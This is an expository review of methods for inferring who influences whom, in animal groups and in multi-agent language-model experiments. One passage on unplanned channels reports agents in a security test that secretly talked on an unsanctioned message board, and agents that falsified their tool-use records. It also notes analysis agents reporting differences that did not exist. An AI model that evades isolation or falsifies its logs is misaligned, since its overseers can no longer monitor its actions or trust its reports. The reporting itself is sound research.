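The agents may also run on different models. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), the platform used a pool of language models during most of this period. Agents on the same model tend to write alike and may make similar choices about whom to follow. An experiment could avoid most of these problems by assigning some follows at random and measuring whether the pairs they connect become more similar than unconnected pairs.

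The platform's design also partly determines whom agents follow. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), an early description of the platform, explains that its language model decided whom an account followed under predefined prompt rules. The follow network has unusually many agents with about 10 to 25 connections, a pattern Hashemi and Macy compare to bot-like following on other platforms. The prompt rules could be responsible, but nobody has tested this.

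### Emergence under imposed wiring

Researchers call a group pattern emergent if it arises from the members' interactions without anyone having specified it. When a designer sets the communication network, it is often unclear how much of the pattern was specified. For one question in El and colleagues' study, groups on a random network kept their initial majority answer in all four repeats, while groups on a square grid switched to the opposite answer in all four. No prompt told the agents what to conclude, but the designer determined the answer by choosing the network, probably without knowing it. El and colleagues note that such cases are uncommon.

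The word is more useful when the comparison is stated. Claims about interaction need a comparison with a group of agents that have the same prompts but don't communicate, and claims about structure need one with a random network that has the same number of links per agent. Hashemi and Macy made the second comparison for their follow network. The average distance between two agents was 3.0 steps, about the same as in randomly rewired networks, so the short paths follow from the number of links and don't show how agents choose contacts. About 43% of follows were mutual, which would be very rare in a random network of that size. The mutual following needs an explanation, although a prompt that encourages agents to follow back would be enough.

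Some of the patterns that Dochkina calls emergent also need a comparison. Groups of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names across their tasks, but the tasks differed and the sampling temperature was 0.7, so a single agent would also have produced many names. Some agents chose not to contribute, but the Sequential arrangement explicitly offered them that option. The agents determined only who withdrew and how often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 0.8%.

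The case for emergence is stronger when the same rules produce different patterns in different runs. For example, Wang imposed the three lanes of his circular track, but the direction of traffic in the inner lane varied from run to run.

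## Estimating who influences whom

Biologists have mostly relied on timing to find the effective network in a group of animals, because an individual that influences another should act first.

### Time lags

Suppose one pigeon regularly turns a fraction of a second before another. To find the delay, researchers compare the heading s_i of bird i at time t with the heading s_j of bird j a little later:

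C_ij(τ) = average over t of s_i(t) · s_j(t + τ)

The delay τ_ij is the value of τ that maximizes C_ij. In *Coordinated Behaviour in Pigeon Flocks*, bird i counts as the leader of the pair if τ_ij is positive, meaning that j repeats i's headings later. The delays of all pairs give a network of leaders and followers. Das, Kenkre and colleagues (2023), in *Misconceptions about quantifying animal encounter and interaction processes*, list similar uses with foraging bats and laboratory fish, and complain that such measures provide no common scale for comparing species.

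According to the review *Collective motion* (2010), a pigeon's place in the hierarchy of such a network correlates strongly with its average position in the flock. *Interaction rules underlying group decisions in homing pigeons* offers speed as an explanation. In its simulation, a difference in speed was enough to make one bird lead. Among real pigeons, the leaders were those that flew faster when alone. A leader may therefore just be fast, although fast birds may also be surer of the way home.

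In flocks of hooded gulls, the distance between two birds along the direction of flight equals their speed times the delay between their turns. A gull flying 5 metres behind another at 15 metres a second would turn a third of a second later, at the same place. This relation doesn't show that one gull is following the other, because Perna and colleagues' simulated particles, which shared a path and ignored one another, would show it too. *Bounded entropy production constrains hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks* (2026) estimated the hierarchy from the pigeons' routes instead and found larger flocks more egalitarian. It then checked the estimates against turning delays, which can arise without following.

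### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy measures how much better X's current state lets us predict Y's next state if we already know Y's current state. It uses the same entropy as the vote shares, but with logarithms to base 2, so the unit is the bit and a fair coin has an entropy of 1:

T(X→Y) = H(Y_{t+τ} | Y_t) − H(Y_{t+τ} | Y_t, X_t)

H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows Z.

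The two simultaneous agents that copy each other with probability 0.95 have uncorrelated same-round answers, but the transfer entropy between them is 0.71 bits in each direction. A's current answer does not help predict its next one, so the first term is 1 bit. Once B's current answer is known, there is only a 5% chance that A's next answer differs from it, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty.

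Including Y's own state matters because an agent's past can predict its future. If we ignore this, two agents that each stick to the same answer for long periods will seem to predict each other. *Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion* (2020) makes this objection to time-delayed mutual information, a simpler measure that leaves out Y's own past.

Transfer entropy also detects relations that no correlation between two individuals would reveal. Suppose A answers at random, and B keeps its answer when A says "yes" and switches when A says "no". Neither A's answer nor B's current answer alone helps to predict B's next answer, but together they determine it, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit. Information that two sources provide only jointly is called synergy.

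### Direct and indirect influence

Transfer entropy considers two individuals at a time, so it can't separate direct from indirect influence. If X influences Z and Z influences Y, the transfer entropy from X to Y is positive, as *Information Flows?* (2015) points out, although X never affects Y directly. Causation entropy deals with this by also taking the others into account:

C(X→Y | Z) = H(Y_{t+τ} | Z_t) − H(Y_{t+τ} | Z_t, X_t)

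Z can be any set of individuals and usually includes Y itself. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) proves that if Z contains every true influence on Y, the causation entropy from any other individual to Y is 0.

Lord, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Inference of Causal Information Flow in Collective Animal Behavior*, applied causation entropy to laboratory midges in 126 swarming events. For each midge, they started with a set containing only that midge and repeatedly added the other midge with the largest causation entropy, until no candidate contributed significantly. They then removed any midge that had become redundant. A contribution counted as significant if its value exceeded 99% of those obtained by randomly shuffling the candidate's data, typically 1,000 times.

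Lord and colleagues used one second of flight, or 100 images, for each calculation. They used each midge's acceleration as its state, partly because acceleration is less similar to its own recent values than position or velocity is. They chose a lag of 0.05 seconds because midges tend to fly straight for up to 0.1 seconds before swerving.

On average, two to three other midges influenced each midge, however large the swarm. In more than 95% of cases no midge had more than five of these "causal neighbours". The links changed quickly. In one swarm of five, midges 2 and 4 influenced midge 1, and a third of a second later midges 3 and 4 did. The nearest causal neighbour was often not the nearest midge. It was typically further away than if midges had followed their nearest neighbour four times out of five and a random midge otherwise.

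Lord and colleagues say they use "causal" to mean predictive, since they didn't intervene. There are also two reasons to doubt the details. First, one hundred images are few for analysing accelerations in three dimensions, and each midge added to the set makes the next influence harder to detect, so the procedure might stop at two or three neighbours even if a midge attended to ten. Second, scrambling a midge's data destroys the smoothness of its flight. Unrelated smooth curves match by chance more often than scrambled ones, so some links may be spurious. Spurious links are as likely to involve distant midges as near ones, which would contribute to the finding about distance.

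### A false leader

Turn order can make an agent look like a leader even when no other agent reads its output. Suppose agents A and B don't read each other's output, but both read a news feed that delivers a random + or − each turn. A repeats each item immediately, and B, whose turn comes later, repeats it one turn afterwards.

| Turn | Feed | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | |
| 2 | − | − | + |
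| 3 | − | − | − |
| 4 | + | + | − |
| 5 | − | − | + |

B's next answer always equals A's current one. Because the feed is random, B's current answer doesn't help to predict its next one, so H(B_{t+1} | B_t) is 1 bit. Adding A's current answer removes all of this uncertainty, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit, the maximum. The transfer entropy from B to A is 0. A time-lag analysis would also show A leading B by one turn.

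Conditioning on the feed corrects this. The current feed item already determines B's next answer, so A provides no further information about it and the causation entropy from A to B is 0. Lord and colleagues illustrate the same situation for midges, where a signal from a common source reaches one insect later than another. They could condition only on midges they had filmed, but an agent log usually contains the feed.

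A causation entropy of 0 doesn't prove that A has no influence, because the table would be the same if B copied A and A copied the feed perfectly. The two cases differ when A makes errors. Suppose A misreports 5% of the items. If B reads A, it repeats A's errors and the causation entropy rises to 0.29 bits, but if B reads the feed, it stays at 0. Shared errors are weaker evidence of copying if A and B run the same model, because they may misread the same item in the same way. If the log records what B read, checking it is easier and more reliable than either calculation.

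### What text changes

The natural way to estimate agent A's influence on agent B is to compare each of B's messages with whatever B had read before writing it. A lag in seconds means little because agents' messages arrive at irregular intervals. Measuring the lag in turns is better, but B may have read three messages from A since its last turn, or none.

The number of possible states is a bigger problem. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different messages of 20 tokens. In practice almost no message occurs twice, so counting frequencies doesn't work. If a log has 100 pairs of messages and all the messages are different, the estimated mutual information is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, for any two agents. The estimated transfer entropy is always 0, because each of B's messages has had only one successor and so seems to predict it perfectly.

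Researchers therefore reduce messages to a few categories or scores, and which ones they choose affects what influence they can find. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) describes earlier studies that tracked the topics or toxicity of Twitter users' posts. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) compared how each language model behaved with other models and when talking to itself. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners' use of boldface and of phrases that end a conversation, but the results suggest that one model can shape the form of a conversation without fully determining its meaning. A researcher who coded only topics could miss most of this influence on form.

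Goodall and colleagues avoid coding by using a language model as the estimator. They measure the probability the model assigns to a speaker's next message, then block its access to the other speaker's earlier messages and measure again. The average difference in log probability is their semantic transfer entropy. In 300 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, it was 1.70 bits per piece of text from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction.

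The gap may partly reflect how much context each speaker supplies. If the persuader does most of the explaining, hiding the persuader's messages leaves the model with little context. Goodall and colleagues warn that the measure supports conclusions about influence only if no hidden common cause, such as a shared topic, affects both speakers. Copies of a model answering the same question violate that condition because they share the question and the model's preferences.

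### Why small samples exaggerate

Estimates of mutual information from short records are too high on average. Two agents that each flip a fair coin share no information, but over four rounds their flips will often look related by chance. These errors don't cancel out, because an estimate can't be negative. Over four rounds, the estimate averages 0.24 bits instead of 0.

Transfer entropy has the same problem. With two possible answers and ten transitions from one turn to the next, the estimate averages nearly 0.2 bits even when the agents are independent. With 100 transitions, it averages about 0.015 bits. Coding the messages into more categories makes the problem worse, because the same record is spread over more combinations of states. An eight-round agent debate is therefore very short for estimating transfer entropy.

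The usual remedy is to shuffle the data, compute the measure again, and either subtract the shuffled value from the original or test the original against it. The result depends on what the shuffle removes, so if it removes a shared trend as well as the interaction, the difference includes the effects of both.

### A guessing game without messages

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (ICLR 2026), Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. The software picks a hidden number. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the sum equals the hidden number. Agents can't send messages, don't see one another's guesses and don't know the size of the group. After each round, they all receive the same feedback, "too high" or "too low".

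Identical strategies usually fail. Suppose the hidden number is 87 and all ten agents guess the middle of the remaining range each round. They might guess 25, 12, 6, 9, 7 and 8, with sums of 250, 120, 60, 90, 70 and 80. Because all ten guesses are the same, the sum is always a multiple of ten and can't equal 87. For the agents to win, their guesses have to differ, for example with seven guessing 9 and three guessing 8.

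Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts, at a sampling temperature of 1. The Plain prompt explains the game and recommends halving the range. Persona adds a description of a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. ToM (for "theory of mind") includes a persona and tells the agent to consider, as a secondary approach, what others might guess and to complement them. The share of groups that won didn't differ significantly between the prompts.

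For each agent, Riedl took the guess minus an equal share of the hidden number, and split the values into a high and a low half. The group signal V is the group's error, the sum of the guesses minus the hidden number. The first measure compares how well V predicts its own next value with how well the individual agents X_k predict it:

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. A positive S means the whole contains more predictive information than the sum of its parts. A negative S is inconclusive, because information that all ten agents share counts once in the first term but ten times in the second.

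The second measure takes two agents at a time and splits the information that they carry about their joint next state into four parts:

I(X_i, X_j; next state of both) = unique to i + unique to j + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. The group's score is the median synergy over all pairs. For three agents, I₃ is the information they together carry about the next group error, and G₃ is I₃ minus the information that the best pair provides.

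Riedl shuffled the data in two ways. One shuffle swaps the guesses of different agents within a round, which keeps the sum but destroys any lasting roles. The other rearranges the rounds in blocks of two, which breaks the longer sequence of events. The table shows results from the second shuffle, as p-values unless marked as percentages. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.

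| Measure | Plain | Persona | ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| S above 0, time trend removed | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| I₃ above 0, time trend removed | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Riedl concludes that all three kinds of group are capable of emergence, but that only the ToM prompt turned a collection of agents into a coordinated collective. The evidence for S within single groups is weak, because only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. A test combining all groups was still highly significant, which can happen if many groups score slightly above their shuffled versions or if a few have p-values of practically 0.

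G₃, the information a third agent adds beyond the best pair, was around 0 with the Persona and theory-of-mind (ToM) prompts. Riedl attributes the stability of the ToM groups to pairwise alignment, in which agents carry largely redundant information. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted winning, but groups with both won more often (p = 0.014).

Four other models played the game in 100 groups per prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash won 60% of games with Plain, 75% with Persona and 71% with ToM. Llama 3.1 8B won 11%, 14% and 5.5% with the same prompts. The combined test for S was significant for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3. It was not significant for Gemini, which won the most games of the four, although Gemini's corrected values were above 0 with both persona prompts. Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles about what the others might do, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept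 re-evaluating it.

### The same feedback for everyone

Every agent in this game reads the feedback and adjusts to it, as with the news feed. But this feedback also depends on the agents, because the software adds up their guesses and the sum determines what everyone reads next. The agents therefore influence one another, but only through this one shared signal.

Adding the guesses together can produce a positive S by itself. Suppose ten agents each aim 3 below their equal share after "too high" and 3 above it after "too low", with random scatter around that aim (standard deviation 10). No agent has a role or thinks about the others. The group error changes sign in 83% of rounds, so V gives 0.34 bits of information about its next value. A single agent's guess gives about 0.025 bits, or 0.25 for all ten, because scatter obscures the pattern in one guess but averages out in the sum. S is then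 about +0.09 bits. Riedl's median S over all groups, after removing the time trend, was 0.07.

Riedl controls for this problem in several ways. The strictest control compares the agents with naive players that always guess the middle of the remaining range, and computes synergy only on how the agents' behaviour differs from theirs. The naive players win only if the hidden number is divisible by the group size. The median S was still 0.11 after this correction.

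With three bins for the guesses instead of two, pair synergy remained significant after the correction only with the ToM prompt (p = 0.025, against 0.999 for Plain and 0.896 for Persona). When Riedl instead removed a simple time trend, also with three bins, pair synergy was clearly significant for Plain and Persona but not for ToM (p = 0.991). Riedl considers the first comparison the better test of coordination and attributes the second result to sparse data. In an analysis of only the first ten rounds, S was again significant only for ToM (p = 0.028).

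But the naive players' behaviour has no scatter, so subtracting it doesn't remove the effect in the example above. A better baseline would be ten independent players that respond to the feedback as noisily as GPT-4.1 does. Another would be to swap the feedback between groups, as in the test that replaces messages with ones from other runs.

The evidence that the prompts had an effect is stronger than the evidence for synergy. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, and shared feedback alone cannot easily explain the large rise in I₃ with the ToM prompt, since all groups received that feedback. But agents that respond to feedback more consistently would also have a higher I₃, even without complementary roles.

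In a later paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) still describe the experiment as confirming emergence, but in their guidelines they tell researchers to rule out shared cues, each agent's dependence on its own past, and small-sample bias. They also distinguish synergy in recorded behaviour from synergy that an intervention would reveal, and joint behaviour from a joint mechanism. In the example with random scatter, the behaviour is synergistic, but the only joint mechanism is the sum that the software computes.

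## What tracks and logs each leave out

Errors in tracks or logs carry over into any estimate of who influences whom. As Takahashi and Azechi (2026) point out in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Animal Tracking for Behavioral Analysis*, if tracking software swaps the labels of two animals, the one that approached appears to be the one that was approached. Tracking is also often least reliable when animals are close together, which is when most social behaviour happens.

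### Errors in animal tracks

Many errors begin with an occlusion, when one animal hides another from a camera. Suppose birds A and B overlap in the left camera's images for three frames. The software then has four candidate paths through the overlap: A to A, B to B, A to B and B to A. Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues (2013), in *GReTA*, keep all four and compare them with the other cameras' images, in which the birds may not overlap. The two correct paths match those images throughout, and the two mixed ones match only part of the time. The difficulty is that the number of candidate paths P grows exponentially with the length of the recording:

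P = N · e^(αT)

Here N is the number of animals, T is the number of frames, and α measures how often paths branch. In the group's recordings, α was typically between 0.001 and 0.2. With α = 0.02 and 500 frames, each animal has about 22,000 candidate paths per camera, so the program solves short stretches first and then joins them.

In 12 starling flocks and 7 midge swarms, between 72% and 99% of the resulting tracks covered more than nine tenths of the recording. Nobody knows the true paths of wild birds, so these percentages measure how often tracks break, not how often they are wrong. While a track is broken, the animal is missing from the data. If two birds were following the missing one and reacted at slightly different times, the first to react may seem to lead the second, as with the two agents that read the same news feed.

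Avoiding broken tracks can mean accepting more swapped identities. On a public test recording, GReTA followed 83% of the animals for at least four fifths of the time and swapped identities 9 times. An older method followed 97% of them but made 97 swaps. Which method is better depends on the measure. Polarization at a given moment can be calculated without knowing which bird is which, but leadership and transfer entropy can't. *TRex, a fast multi-animal tracking system with markerless identification* makes the same distinction, and adds that animals that stay out of view too long can't be told apart when they return. Uncorrected swaps accumulate until the identities are completely shuffled.

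Newer programs recognise each animal by its appearance. Torrents, Costa and de Polavieja (2026), in *New idtracker.ai rethinks multi-animal tracking as a representation learning problem*, train a neural network on pairs of images from the video itself. Two images from one unbroken stretch of track must show the same animal, and images from two stretches that overlap in time must show different animals, so nobody has to label them. On 33 videos of flies, zebrafish and mice, the new program's average identification score was 99.92%. The original program averaged 98.39% and scored only 70% on one video of 100 flies. The new program works well as long as more than about a quarter of the arena is visible. These scores exclude the moments when animals cross, when the software works out positions from the identities before and after.

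A high percentage of tracked frames can also hide where the errors are. In three two-hour recordings of tetras, a small schooling fish, *Habituation determines spatial position in Hyphessobrycon herbertaxelrodi shoals* (2024) reports confident identities for 98.5% to 99.0% of frames. The remaining frames total 72 to 108 seconds per recording, typically when fish hid one another. The researchers interpolated positions in those frames and corrected them by hand, but a sudden swerve during the gap may still be lost. *Collective departures and leadership in zebrafish* instead excluded recordings in which one or two fish were missing for 5 to 10 seconds. If fish that swim close together hide one another more often, excluding those recordings favours groups whose members swim farther apart.

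Tracking outdoors is harder. In *Multi-view Tracking, Re-ID, and Social Network Analysis of a Flock* (2022), a study of similar-looking birds in an aviary, 44% of short tracks ended within 0.1 metres of the bird's true position and 33% ended more than 0.5 metres away. The software sometimes swapped the identities of birds that stayed side by side for several seconds. *Zero-Shot Multi-Animal Tracking in the Wild* (2025) reports that its main source of error was animals the software failed to detect. The reference labels researchers use to score such programs are also imperfect. When annotators relabelled 96 clips from *VastMAT* (2026), 424 of 427 identities were consistent within a clip, but each clip was only 20 frames long.

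Errors in position matter more when researchers use the positions to compute velocities. Attanasi and colleagues estimate that they measured the distance between two midges 5 centimetres apart to within 0.15 centimetres. By their figures, a midge moves about 0.75 centimetres from one frame to the next. An error of 0.15 centimetres at right angles to its flight would change its computed direction by 11 degrees. That change hardly matters in a disordered swarm, but in a flock with a polarization of 0.97, where birds fly within about 14 degrees of the average direction, errors of that size would obscure much of the deviation that the connected correlation measures.

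### Body orientation and direction of travel

Better cameras don't remove every problem with headings. Mora and colleagues calculated heading from one position to the next, so it is a direction of travel, and an animal's body may face another way. Salahshour (2026), in *Bearing, heading and the perceptual geometry of collective motion*, examined how much this matters for deciding whether animals in flocks and schools turn to match their neighbours' headings, as the Vicsek model assumes, or respond only to where the neighbours are. He calls the direction in which a neighbour lies its bearing.

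Salahshour predicted each animal's turning from terms for its neighbours' bearings and terms for their headings. He first tried this on simulated animals that respond only to bearings, so the heading terms should have contributed nothing. The heading terms made up at most 0.085% of the fitted signal across nine simulated conditions when he used the true body orientation, but as much as 9% when he computed headings from the same animals' movement.

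A delay in perception can also imitate heading matching, because an animal that steers towards where its neighbour was a moment ago will partly follow the neighbour's movement. Let K(d) be the strength of its response to a neighbour at distance d, v the neighbour's speed and τ the delay. The apparent strength of alignment g is then proportional to

g(d) ∝ −(τv / 2d) · (rate of change of d·K(d) with distance)

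If K(d) decays as e^(−d/ξ), then g is negative at distances below ξ and positive beyond. An animal that ignores headings would therefore seem to turn away from the headings of neighbours closer than ξ and towards the headings of those farther away.

Results from the real recordings were similarly unstable. In tetras filmed at 500 frames a second, body orientation typically differed from the direction of travel by 19 degrees. As a baseline, Salahshour replaced each fish's neighbours with those from another trial, much as agents can be given messages from another run. When he measured turning over a window centred on each observation, the real neighbours' headings explained no more than the swapped ones. When he measured it over the following tenth of a second, they explained an additional 0.24% of the variance in turning (uncertainty range 0.05% to 0.44%). In groups of five walking pigeons,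 headings accounted for 5.5% of the social effect when he used body orientation and 21.8% when he used direction of travel. Switching between the two also changes the turning that the model predicts, and it doesn't show which direction the birds respond to.

To find out what such results can prove, Salahshour planted a known interaction. He fitted a bearing-only model to each set of recordings and then made every simulated animal a also turn towards the heading of each neighbour b:

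added turning = A · sin(φ_b − φ_a)

Here φ_a and φ_b are the two headings, and A is a strength he chose. For each strength, he ran the simulated data 400 times through every step of the original analysis, including the comparison with swapped neighbours.

A reliable method would detect the interaction more often as A increases. For the fish, with centred windows, the detection rate first fell and then rose, because a moderate planted response cancelled a spurious response in the opposite direction. For pairs of pigeons, when the birds' positions were held at their recorded values, the method missed even the strongest planted interaction in almost every repetition. When the positions could change with the headings, it detected that interaction in a fifth to half of the repetitions. The method could also give a positive result for simulated animals that had no heading rule. Its results therefore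 can't settle whether the real animals match headings.

The same check would be useful for agents. A researcher could make one agent copy another with a chosen probability and see whether transfer entropy, estimated from eight rounds, detects the copying.

### Gaps in agent logs

Agent logs avoid most of these errors. The software records the exact text of each message and attaches an identity to it, so agents don't get mixed up the way tracked animals can when one passes in front of another. But even a log of every message sent through the intended channels may leave out some of each model's input.

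Researchers who rent a model see only the text they send to the provider and the text that comes back. The provider may add its own instructions, known as a system prompt. A hidden instruction to be cautious would push every copy towards "hold", changing the shared preference h. If the instruction stays the same, silent groups receive it too, so the baseline accounts for it.

Context trimming is harder to control for. When a conversation gets too long, the provider or the agent software may drop or summarize its oldest part. Suppose 50 agents each write 200 words a round and all read one another, producing 80,000 words in eight rounds. If the model's context has room for 40,000, an agent in the ninth round sees only the last four rounds, although the log lists all the earlier messages as delivered. Agents in a silent group read far less and may never reach the limit, so the two groups would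 differ in trimming as well as communication.

A provider may also update a model without changing its name, which creates the same kind of false correlation as Fortuna and Bertalanič's revision of their prompt partway through their experiment. Suppose an update halfway through lowers each copy's probability of saying "yes" from 0.9 to 0.5. The correlation between two copies, measured against each agent's average over all runs, is then 0.19. In a group of 50, one agent's correlations with the other 49 add up to 9.3, more than the average for any of the midge swarms. Alternating silent and talking groups throughout the experiment would reveal the update, because both would change at the same time.

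Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but some providers return only a summary of it, or nothing. If an agent considered R's objection at length and still answered "release", the log would look as if the agent had ignored R.

Agents also affect one another through files and web pages. In the invented log, R opened the list of changed files, but the log doesn't show what was in it. If P had edited that list a minute earlier, R's "hold" would partly be a response to P, with no message between them. To trace such effects, a researcher would need a copy of each file or page as it was when an agent opened it.

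### Channels nobody planned

The designer's list of permitted messages can also be wrong about which agents are in contact. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a security test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. A researcher who relied on the intended isolation would have wrongly used these runs as a baseline for agents that never communicate.

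METR had to reconstruct what happened from the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. It estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing small parts, and some communication took place elsewhere. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against the exact times of 20 actions.

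In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified records of tool use. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out that agents had altered logs without being detected. Tracking data can have gaps where starlings block one another from the camera, but the birds can't alter the footage.

### From exact text to an agreed reading

Even a log that contains every message can't be used on its own to measure influence. Suppose that in the invented log, Q would have written "release" 70% of the time without P's message, and the message raised this to 95%. P then influenced Q, even though Q would probably have written "release" anyway. Conversely, some changes of answer after a message would have happened without it, as in Hao and colleagues' control without peer information. Repeated queries with and without the message can show whether it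 made a difference.

Most statistics also require someone to decide what each message did. P's last message, "R is right about that file. Hold", could count as agreement with R, as a reversal of P's own position, or as a correction of fact. Each choice gives a different sequence of states. Coding mistakes also add measurement noise, even when the text is recorded exactly. In the news-feed example, B's answers always equalled A's from the turn before, and the transfer entropy was 1 bit. If a coder misreads one message in ten, independently each time, B's coded answers match A's only 82% of the time, and the transfer entropy falls to 0.32 bits.

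Researchers can have two people code the same messages, but the percentage on which they agree has a chance level, as polarization does. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for it:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders each label 10% of the messages "persuasion" and the rest "other", and they agree on 90% of the messages. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 82%, so kappa is only 0.44.

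People can code only a small part of a large log by hand. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and sort the messages, and it merged two of the categories because its classifier could not reliably tell them apart. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The human investigators also made a mistake at first, when they took part of an agent's name for a phase of a project.

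METR's analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent's transcript they were reading. If a second copy of the model coded the messages again, it could make the same mistakes as the first and still produce a high kappa. A better check would be to have people code a sample without seeing the model's labels.

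## Re-running agents and reading their activations

Even a correctly coded log records each decision only once. Biologists who film flocks have the same problem, because a flock never returns to an earlier state. But a researcher can give a language model the same text hundreds of times. With the model's weights, the researcher can also read and change its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

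### Measuring an agent's response

A response function gives the probability that an individual takes each possible action, given the information it receives about the others. Mora and colleagues had to assume the form of this function for starlings and estimate the strength of the response from the tracks. Baumann and Starnini measured the function directly for agents with different numbers of contacts on a network.

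Their agents are users of a social media platform who decide whether to share a political post. The prompt tells the model to maximize engagement, shows it the post, states that m of the k accounts it follows support the post, and asks for a yes or no. The agents have no memory. Baumann and Starnini ran this prompt on Mistral 7B 200 times for each combination of post, k and m, and used the proportion of yes answers as the response f(m, k). They covered 147 values of k between 1 and 155, which required about two million queries for each of four posts. With 200 queries, the standard error of f is at most 3.5 percentage points.

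An agent's response depends on how many contacts it has as well as the fraction that has shared the post. It shares a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts have shared it, but 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts have. The table shows the point at which sharing becomes more likely than not, with ranges across the four posts.

| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
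|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12–18 |

The agents therefore have no fixed fraction or number of sharing contacts at which they share a post. The content of the post matters most when an agent has few contacts. When one of its three contacts had shared the post, the agent shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" 82% of the time and each of the other posts at most 23% of the time.

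Baumann and Starnini see this as agreeing with De Marzo and colleagues, whose agents followed majorities less closely in larger groups, but the resemblance is loose. With 152 contacts, a minority of about a tenth is enough to make an agent share, probably because the prompt doesn't present the other contacts as opponents.

### From one agent to a cascade

Baumann and Starnini tested whether these measurements predict group behaviour by running cascades on networks of 1,000 agents. A random fraction of the agents, the seeds, shared the post at the start. In each round, the software queried every agent whose number of sharing contacts had risen. Agents couldn't undo a share, and the cascade ended when a round added no new sharers.

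An agent that declines is asked again whenever another contact shares. The probability that it has shared by the time m of its contacts have is therefore

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] · [1 − f(2, k)] · … · [1 − f(m, k)]

Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.1 after one contact has shared, 0.2 after two and 0.3 after three. F is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, although the agent never had more than a 30% chance of sharing on any single query.

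Baumann and Starnini used two random networks, with averages of two and five contacts, and a third network with a few highly connected hubs. On each network, they ran 100 cascades per seed fraction with the model making every decision, then replaced the model with random draws from the measured f. Cascades in the two sets were similar in size and began to reach most of the network at similar seed fractions.

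Predictions that ignored the number of contacts failed. Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over all values of k, the number of contacts, so that it depended only on the fraction m/k. On the hub network, the averaged response predicted that a tiny seed would set off a large cascade, but with the full response a large cascade required seeds of 4% to 13%. The average counted every value of k equally, so values of ten or more made up 94% of the weight, although only 11% of the agents had that many contacts. Weighting each value by the number of agents that had it didn't remove the error.

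On the sparsest network, the average instead underestimated sharing of the gun post. When one contact in three had shared it, the average gave a sharing probability of 0.45, compared with a measured 0.82. It therefore failed to predict a cascade that spread from 1.6% of the agents to about 73%. Giving every agent the response measured with 155 contacts generally did no better.

The successful predictions are unsurprising, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. Each decision depends only on the post, m and k, and they used the same prompts for the measurement and the cascades. The failures are more informative because they show how much one omitted variable can distort a prediction.

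The post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than predicted, as did the post about limiting migration, to a lesser extent. Sampling error in f is a plausible cause. A slightly wrong value of f affects every agent with the same number of contacts in every run, so the error doesn't average out, and small errors grow near the point where cascades take off. The study covers only one model and one prompt.

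### Storing a probability for every memory state

Flint and colleagues avoided repeated sampling when they tabulated the answer probabilities for their naming game. With two words and a memory of H rounds, there are

(4^(H+1) − 1) / 3

possible memory states. This gives the 1,365 states for five rounds, but about 1.4 million for ten. The prompt made the model write its word first and its reasons afterwards, so the word always appeared at a known place. They read the model's scores for the two permitted words at that place and turned them into probabilities with the sampling-temperature formula.

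Reading the scores gives the probability of an answer directly, whereas 200 samples only give an estimate. But the researcher needs access to the scores, and the model must answer before it reasons. If it reasons first, the probability of its answer depends on the reasoning it happens to write, so the researcher has to sample many complete replies.

*ValueFlow* (2026) reduces the response to one number. It shows an agent a fixed number of earlier replies, varies the average value score x̄ of those replies, and fits a straight line to the agent's own score y:

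y = βx̄ + c

With a slope of β = 0.5, raising the peers' average by two points raises the agent's score by one. Measuring this slope takes much less compute than running two million queries, but Baumann and Starnini's results suggest that a slope measured with one number of peers may not hold for another.

### Reproducing the context

Baumann and Starnini write that an agent given the same prompt behaves the same in a measurement as in a population. This is true for a model with fixed weights and settings, because the context determines the probabilities of its outputs. In practice, it depends on how exactly the researcher reproduces the context, and seemingly minor details can matter a lot.

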